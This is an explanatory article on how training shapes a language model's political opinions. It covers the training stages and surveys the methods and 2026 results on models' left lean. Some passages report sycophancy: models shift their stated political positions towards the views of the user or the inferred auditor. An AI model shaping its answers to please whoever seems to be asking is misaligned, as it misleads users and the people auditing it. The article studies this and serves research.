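# How far post-training can shift a language model's opinions

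## What is a model's opinion, and which parts of training can change it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. On contested political and moral questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether abortion should be legal, a model's answers tend to lean one way, and they usually lean the same way when the question is repeated. Developers, researchers and governments have tried to change this lean by training the models further, which sometimes has the intended effect but can also have others.

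### From raw text to an assistant

What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Training adjusts those numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous corpus, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Pretraining doesn't target any particular opinion. A corpus will contain editorials for and against immigration, and the model has to predict both.

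Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, and then by a short stage on long documents. For the larger version, these stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The 100-billion-token mix already contained some instructions and worked reasoning, included deliberately to prepare for later training, so the stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

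Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how stances change during training, added the word "Response:" after each question to get its base models to reply at all.

All later training goes by the name of post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model to make that answer more probable. In symbols, SFT minimises

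$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the wanted answer, and π the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to it. The instruct version of Olmo 3 went through roughly 2.2 million such examples, by the count of Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* If the example answers lean to one side, SFT pushes the model that way too, whether or not anybody intended it.

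Some qualities resist this treatment. Tone and politeness, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, are hard to write down as a single correct response, though people can often say which of two responses they like better. Preference optimisation works from such comparisons. One method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices. It then adjusts the language model to maximise

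$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r is the predicted reward, and the second term is a fine for straying from the reference model, normally the one SFT produced. D measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have come apart, and β sets the size of the fine. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves, minimising

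$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with y<sub>w</sub> the preferred answer, y<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the loss falls when the model has raised the preferred answer's probability, relative to where it started, by more than the rejected one's. For opinions, everything hangs on what separates the two answers. If both favour immigration and one is better written, the pair is mostly a lesson in writing.

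Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. This restricts changes to opinions less than it might seem to, since a model pretrained on both sides of the immigration debate can presumably argue either side.

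The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for the older OLMo 2. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, and one branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The result is usually an instruct model, which is trained to follow instructions. Researchers disagree about which of these stages gives the model its opinions, or whether the corpus already did.

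Anyone who holds the weights can carry on training from there, and it need not cost much. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

with γ a fixed scaling factor and B and A two thin matrices, the only parts that change. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. Two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 between them. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the method matches full fine-tuning on small and medium post-training datasets and falls behind once the data outgrow the add-on's capacity. A few thousand slanted answers should fit comfortably.

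### What changes an answer without changing the model

A chatbot's answer also depends on text that the user may never see. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes its own, which among other things tell the model what products the company sells. The published text is not all of it. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the public version, the model described further blocks for memory, web search and other tools. (That is the model's own account of its input, so some caution is in order.)

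Few-shot prompting also works through the input. If a question about immigration comes after three restrictionist answers, the model's answer will often be restrictionist too. In both cases the weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when the text is removed.

A prompt can also fall short of what training achieves. Anthropic includes an instruction to be politically even-handed in the prompt for its claude.ai website, but leaves it out when programmers connect to the model directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without this instruction on politically opposed pairs of requests. The instruction raised consistency of tone from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered consistency of helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed. Training aimed at consistency reached 61.5% for tone and 95.1% for helpfulness.

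Web search is a third influence on the opinions a model expresses. Anthropic explains in an update on its election safeguards that Claude's training data are fixed, so it has a knowledge cutoff and needs search to find out about, say, a newly announced candidate. The pages it finds then shape its answer. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five search-equipped models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election. For profiles with left-leaning views, all five converged on the Communist Party. Taken alone, a convergence like that could come from the models' weights, the pages the search returned, or both. Running the same profiles with search off would help distinguish these explanations.

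### An opinion as a distribution

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology as the fairly stable pattern of positions it expresses under repeated questioning. A model can have an ideology in this sense without believing anything. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideology from their recorded votes. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because reputations and party loyalties hold people's views together, while a model's positions depend heavily on its instructions and the wording of the question. They therefore describe a model as having "a family of conditional response distributions".

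So an opinion, in this sense, is a set of proportions. A stance is the position one answer takes (support, neutral or oppose), and the default opinion is the spread of stances a model gives when nobody has supplied a persona, a user's view or a slant. Bhatia and colleagues write a model's position on a topic T as

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right]$$

which is the probability of each stance s, averaged over many questions x and many answers y. They used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drew five answers to every question, and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of those judgements by hand and found 92% agreement. The stance is towards the topic and not the sentence, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration.

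Drawing several answers to the same question reduces the effect of chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Rewording the question addresses a bigger problem, which is that a model's stance can change with the phrasing. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed stance at least once under simple paraphrase, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that larger models are steadier, but that all remain sensitive to paraphrase and to the order of the answer options.

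Some rewordings also carry political signals. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Across ten topics, changing the terms switched the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed commercial models. The effect was smallest for immigration, at about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

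An opinion test also has to include questions from opposing sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models react to social media posts by politicians from ruling and opposition parties. One model, DictaLM, never opposed any group. That looks like a habit of agreeing, but a test with posts from only one side would have scored it as a political position.

### One question, followed through training

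The example below uses the question "Should the country admit more immigrants?" in 40 wordings, with five answers to each wording. The percentages are invented. The slanted model is the instruct model after further SFT on answers that argue for restricting immigration, and the control is the instruct model after the same amount of further SFT on politically neutral text.

| Model (invented figures) | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
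|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 4% | 45% |
| Instruct model | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Control | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Slanted model | 12% | 8% | 80% |

The jump in neutral answers between the first two rows also appears in real models. Osman and colleagues compared three base models with their instruct versions and found that neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Answers also become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning on a scale where 0 means identical. Averaged over 15 tasks, it fell from 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.11 for the instruct version. But the effect of post-training on answers about immigration varies with the training data. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share on immigration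 rose by 38 percentage points. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, support rose by 15 points and the neutral share hardly rose.

The table includes a control row because further training can change a model's answers whatever the training text is about. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning shifted models' scores on that test, a popular measure of left–right and libertarian–authoritarian leanings, but that the political content of the training data made no distinct difference. In the invented case, opposition rose by 62 points, from 18% to 80%. It rose by 12 points in the control, which had no slanted text, so the slanted text accounts for the other 50.

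### Four things a slant can do

The slant may stay limited to the topic the trainer targeted. In that case, the slanted model still opposes immigration about 80% of the time on wordings that were not in its training data, and it keeps opposing it when a user argues back. It matches the control model on taxes, abortion and all other topics, and it keeps its general skills.

The model may revert to its earlier stance under questioning, argument or further training. Opposition would then fall from 80% towards the original 18%. Reversion during a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, while reversion after more training involves a further change to the weights, so the two need separate tests. Arguing with a model is also an imperfect test, because the model may be adapting to the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models drift towards whatever politics a user professes, with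 gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale between answers to liberal and conservative users. If the slanted model softens for a pro-immigration user, that is weak evidence of reversion until the control has been tested with the same user.

The third possibility is that training changes the model's stance but damages its coherence or skill. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning detect the loss of skill. Bhatia and colleagues ran several on their fine-tuned models and saw no decline. Forgetting does happen, though, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found less of it with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Incoherence is easier to miss because it can look like a strong opinion. A model that answers "no" to "Should the country admit more immigrants?" looks restrictionist, unless it also answers "no" when asked whether the country should admit fewer.

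Or the slant may spread to topics or behaviour absent from the slanted data. The slanted model and the control would then differ on questions the training didn't cover. A difference on border policing would be unsurprising, but one on carbon taxes would be stronger evidence of spread. If the model began giving harmful advice, that would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

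One model can do several of these at once. Here is a possible set of results for the slanted model above, again invented:

| Test (invented figures) | Control | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes immigration, new wordings | 30% | 80% |
| Opposes immigration after a counter-argument | 27% | 45% |
| School maths problems solved | 71% | 63% |
| Opposes a carbon tax | 35% | 52% |

The slant persists when the model is asked plain questions, but it partly reverts after a single counter-argument, which reduces it by 35 points, compared with three for the control. The model has also become somewhat worse at arithmetic and has acquired a view on carbon taxes that nobody trained it to hold.

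## How are default opinions measured, and where do current models stand?

Most tests of a model's opinions use surveys written for people. Since people have already answered the questions, researchers can compare a model's answers with those of Democrats, pensioners or a whole country. But a model doesn't take a survey the way a person does, and the format of the test can affect its answers.

### Comparing a model with survey respondents

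*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early and influential test of this kind. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, on subjects from guns to privacy. Each poll includes thousands of individual answers and the respondents' demographic details, which the researchers used to work out how answers were distributed among the US public and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

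The researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives each letter as the next token. They exclude the "refused" option and every token that isn't one of the letters, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the model's default opinion on that question, so the researchers don't need to sample repeated answers.

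Comparing the model's spread of answers with the public's takes a measure of distance. The options usually have an order, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", and many standard measures ignore it. If every respondent said "A great deal", those measures would treat a model that always says "A fair amount" as no closer than one that always says "Not at all". OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other, where moving all of the probability by one option costs 1. The alignment between two spreads, averaged over a set of questions Q, is

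$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right]$$

where N is the number of options without the refusal. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a question about cutting immigration has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". People's answers split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's split 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. For options on a line, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

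| Options counted so far (invented figures) | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| First two | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First three | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gaps add up to 1.25. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.42, so the alignment is about 0.58.

This score doesn't show in which direction a model's opinions differ from people's. If people split evenly across the four options, a model that always picks the first and a model that always picks the last both score 0.5, although their answers are opposite. To find the direction, researchers compare the model with several groups and see which one it matches best.

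The original study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs that are long obsolete, so its findings are mostly of historical interest. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study matched the US public better than any model did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

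A higher score with liberals doesn't necessarily mean a model is more liberal. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, scoring 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, but ada, a tiny base model that didn't lean liberal at all, scored 0.798 with liberals. The likely reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Because real liberals disagree with each other, a model that is certain of the typical liberal answer matches them worse than one that spreads its probability across the options.

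Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Their similarity score uses a different distance, Jensen–Shannon, which ignores the order of the options. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, came closest to respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how a Russian would answer, but not when it was asked in Russian. On some questions, asking it to answer as a Russian made it overshoot. It chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is moral, compared with about 31% of Russians.

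### When the model has to pick a side

Many studies use the Political Compass Test instead. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce an economic coordinate and a social one.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, most of the ten models they tested usually didn't pick one. Three of the four GPT versions never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave one only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it couldn't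 express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63. Only six were refusals. Forcing a choice removes these answers, even though a user asking the same question would have seen them.

The forced answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's own website placed them in 2020. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions.

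Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and still told them to take a clear stance. The usual answer changed from "agree" to "disagree" on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed the other way. The researchers describe the overall effect as a move towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. But a simpler explanation for the one-way change is that models agree more readily when they are choosing from a list. The political direction of the shift would then depend on how the test's designers phrased each proposition.

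Although the size of the lean varied, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart across all the multiple-choice paraphrases. Defenders of the test rely on this consistent direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, justifies using the test by citing researcher David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires.

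That defence is weaker if the questionnaires share a flaw. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a forced choice can't distinguish a model with liberal views from one whose forced answers happen to be scored as liberal. In the paper's own test, a model completed open-ended sentences by listing perspectives on both sides. The paper tested only one model, so it can't show that the left lean is an artefact in all models.

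Comparing models' answers across different kinds of decisions gives better evidence. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with like-minded candidates, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models' answers placed them on the left, but their votes on real referendum proposals were closest to the positions of centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If most of the proposals on a test call for reform, this tendency to vote no is easy to mistake for conservatism.

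### Reversed statements, open answers and repeated tests

Researchers can control for a model's tendency to say yes or no regardless of the statement by also asking about the reverse statement. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) pairs each policy statement with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite. A model passes if it gives the same stance on the paraphrase and the reverse stance on the other two. People aren't always consistent either, so the researchers had six students answer 200 statements built in the same way to find a realistic pass mark.

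Open answers let a model stay neutral when a multiple-choice question offers no neutral option. They also avoid the agree/disagree format, in which models are known to favour agreement, and are closer to what users normally get from a chatbot. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave these last two reasons for running parts of their framing experiment in both formats. Another model usually then sorts the free text into stances. GPT-4 did this with at least 99% accuracy against human labels for the two models Röttger and colleagues examined.

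It also helps to measure avoidance separately from lean. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, collected open answers to 105 prompts on US politics and had a model mark each as some degree of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". They then fitted an item response model, a tool from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder than others. In its standard form, the probability that a model avoids question i is

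$$\Pr(\text{avoid}_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the tested model's position on a scale, β is the point on that scale at which avoiding the question becomes more likely than not, and α is how sharply the question separates models. A second stage estimates left or right lean using only the answers that don't avoid the question. To calibrate the scale, the researchers trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. The original models often avoided the questions and showed no clear lean. Both are weak by 2026 standards, and newer models may take sides more often.

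A test can also give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires ten times each. On nearly every axis, more than 90% of the variation in scores came from differences between models rather than chance. Nearly all the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. But the Compass's social axis, which is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation with another questionnaire's authority scale (0.05). Its correlation with cultural progressivism was −0.64. The "libertarian" label was therefore misleading, because a model can get it by expressing progressive views on sex and religion without particularly objecting to state power.

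Some sources of error are harder to remove. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that wording, language and answer format could all change the scores. The economic coordinate is especially unreliable because it is based on only 18 questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on all three of its tests, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. If models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, their scores on a standard test with no such cue may partly reflect what they infer about the sort of person who runs political tests on chatbots.

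*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) infers a model's opinions from its reactions over a longer conversation instead of a questionnaire. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it makes the default opinion harder to isolate because each turn gives the model something new to adapt to.

### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

Calling a model left or right also requires a reference point. In the 2026 version of their paper, Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with people whose politics are well documented. They had the models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and answer 46 policy questions as ordinary voters. Each comparison left out a few models. For Congress they used W-NOMINATE, a standard political science method that infers positions from voting patterns. It places members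 who nearly always vote together close to each other, and nobody has to decide in advance which votes are liberal.

| Comparison group | Where the models landed |
|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | Across almost the whole gap between the two parties on the main partisan scale, but liberal on civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | All to the left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy |
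| 60,000 US voters | All on the Democratic side, some beyond the average strong Democrat |

Individual models also ranked differently across measures. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills but among the most liberal on the voter survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. A model's left-to-right rank on one of these scales is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

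The paper's main finding is that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset each other. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Its average over topics would be a poor guide to how it answers questions about the police.

On the voter survey, however, about half of all positions, counting each model on each issue, were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. The left lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On immigration, guns and taxes, most models fell between those two averages.

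The researchers also measured how mixed each set of answers was. They scored conservative answers +1 and liberal ones −1 and took the variance, which for a share p of conservative answers equals

$$4p(1-p)$$

On this measure, an even mix of answers scores 1 and complete one-sidedness scores 0. The average model scored 0.60, which makes it more one-sided than the median voter (0.79) and almost the same as strong partisans (0.61). A respondent with a score of 0.60 gives about 82% of its answers to one side.

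The result reversed on court cases, where the median model scored 0.99 on a similar measure, against 0.30 for the justices. A score of 0.99 means the model's votes split almost evenly between the two parties' typical positions. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. A model that fails to identify that direction will split its votes and look moderate, so the voter survey is better evidence about opinions on policy.

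But that survey forces a choice between one-word answers, so the objection from Röttger and colleagues applies to it. The researchers tried five other versions of the prompt and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average was about 0.7 for most versions and above 0.6 when they asked the model to answer "as an LLM", which is decent agreement, though some answers changed. These averages cover only 33 of the 43 models. The other ten didn't take a side on at least half the questions under every version, and a forced answer means least for models like those.

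A further experiment meets the objection more directly. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, put them to five other models, and had three judge models classify every response. These are the results for the 883 questions on which all three judges returned valid ratings:

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original responses) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
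| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Every model gave more liberal responses than conservative ones, so the lean isn't just a product of forced choices. But it is much smaller than it appears in the survey, because most responses took no side. The three judges agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.38), and all came from companies with a model in the table, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

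### Two other tests from 2026

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models inside stories to try to get past neutral answers. In one of its 20 scenarios, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the model's character to sue. Crime then falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction and is later interrogated after a false match. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and a public response. Judge models rate these on ten traits and combine the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

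Models committed more firmly to a stance in the stories than in answers to direct questions, averaging 4.47 out of 5 compared with 3.08. Seven models scored left of centre, between 25 and 39 in one set of results and between 14 and 28 in another. The exception was Grok 4.1, whose average the paper reports as −7.8, −17.8 and −22.7 in different places. The −7.8 figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

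Zero isn't neutral on this scale, though. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, it scored +15.5. This is probably partly because the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing. A hypothetical response rated 18 out of 20 for nuance, 5 for certainty and 10 for everything else would score +12 without favouring any policy. Relative to +15.5, several of the seven models are only slightly to the left.

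Their positions on particular policies were also mixed. All eight would let a speaker with "extreme views" give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage and GPT supported it. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's own tendencies from those of the character it plays.

The Washington Post ran a simpler test in June 2026. It put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained arguments from the left, from the right or from both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, did so in 50%. The figures were 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3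 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%. (All of these percentages would fit a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, each answer is worth more than three points.)

These figures are far higher than the ones for real users' questions. Both tests included DeepSeek V4, but in different sizes. The smaller version gave liberal responses to 16.6% of users' questions, while the larger gave one-sidedly left-leaning answers to 70% of the Post's. Model size might explain some of the gap, but the questions probably explain more. The Post asked about disputes such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy, while the users' questions also covered history and international relations. The Decoder notes that the right-leaning position on some of the Post's topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer there doesn't always indicate political preference.

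Together, the tests are fairly strong evidence that most models from the first half of 2026 leaned left on US policy questions when they took a side. How often they took a side varied a lot between models and even more between tests. There is much less evidence for other countries, and the Swiss referendum results are a reason not to assume the same lean there.

### What a change in a score can mean

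Researchers use scores like these to judge whether training has changed a model's opinion, but a score can change for reasons that have little to do with opinion. Suppose an immigration test has 20 statements, 15 of which favour restriction. Before training, the model agrees with half of the statements on each side, so 50% of its answers are restrictionist. Training then makes it more agreeable, and it now agrees with 70% of the statements on each side. The restrictionist share rises to 60%. On a test with ten statements on each side, the share would have stayed at 50%.

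Neutral answers can mislead in a similar way. The invented instruct model in the previous section supported immigration in 62% of its answers and was neutral in 20%. A score that leaves out neutral answers would put its support at 77.5%. If further training turned all the neutral answers into opposition, that score would drop to 62%, even though the model would support immigration as often as before. With an alignment score like OpinionQA's, a model can move away from every group at once just by becoming more certain.

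A shift is better evidence of a changed stance if it also appears on reversed statements and in open answers, and if it is clearly larger than the shift in a control model. Even then, it is evidence only about the topics and settings tested. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend "local" claims, such as a claim about how a model writes opinion pieces on immigration, rather than claims about its values. A before-and-after score also can't show whether the new stance will persist after counterarguments or further training.

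A model's score also doesn't predict its effect on users. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with chatbots chosen for their measured liberal or conservative lean on the topic. When the chatbots talked naturally, their estimated effect on people's positions was −0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Instructing the same chatbots to argue for one side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

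## Do the opinions come from the corpus or from post-training?

The tests in the previous section mostly measured finished chatbots, so they can't show which stage of training produced the left lean. The model may be reproducing a left lean in the pretraining corpus, or the base model may have no clear lean until post-training adds one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a model's opinions, because repeating post-training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining.

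### Evidence for the corpus

The corpus explanation draws heavily on *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). According to *MillStone* (2025), they showed that pretraining on politically biased text shifts a model's outputs. But this can explain the political lean of ordinary models only if ordinary training text is politically biased too.

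In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for a political lean in the training data of three open model families: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took random samples, leaving out code and maths, and had two language models label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included all documents that weren't political.

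| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

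Over 93% of the documents in every set were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a trial on news articles.

Ceron and colleagues also checked where documents came from by matching their web addresses to 94 popular US news sites. They found that 80–86% of the matched documents came from sites that lean left. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, by their definition, 74 of the 94 sites (79%) lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on every site would give nearly the same result.

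A corpus and a model can lean the same way by coincidence, so Ceron and colleagues compared them issue by issue. They asked each model about 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites, with rewordings and reversals, and drew 2,160 answers per statement. From these they calculated a stance between −1 (always opposes) and 1 (always supports) on eight policy issues. For the training data, they counted the documents that support a policy (S) and those that oppose it (O), and calculated

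$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

In a sample of the main pretraining corpus for the older OLMo 2, for example, 413 documents supported restricting immigration and 588 opposed it, which gives a score of −0.17 (supporting minus opposing, divided by their total). In the model's SFT data, 17 supported it and 87 opposed it, which gives −0.67.

Ceron and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the data's eight stances and the model's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and datasets. Pythia's was the lowest, at 0.66, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Olmo 3's base model already correlated at 0.91–0.92 with its pretraining data, and post-training raised the figure only slightly, to 0.93–0.96. The researchers take this as a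 sign that the link between data and opinions forms during pretraining.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Four of the eight policies are left-wing, such as a larger welfare state, and four are right-wing, such as restricting immigration. Any model that leans consistently left will support the first four and oppose the other four, and the training data follow the same pattern. A model that fully supported every left-wing policy and fully opposed every right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.93 with the OLMo 2 pretraining sample, calculated from the paper's document counts. The correlation would be the same whether the model got its politics from the corpus, post-training or a system prompt.

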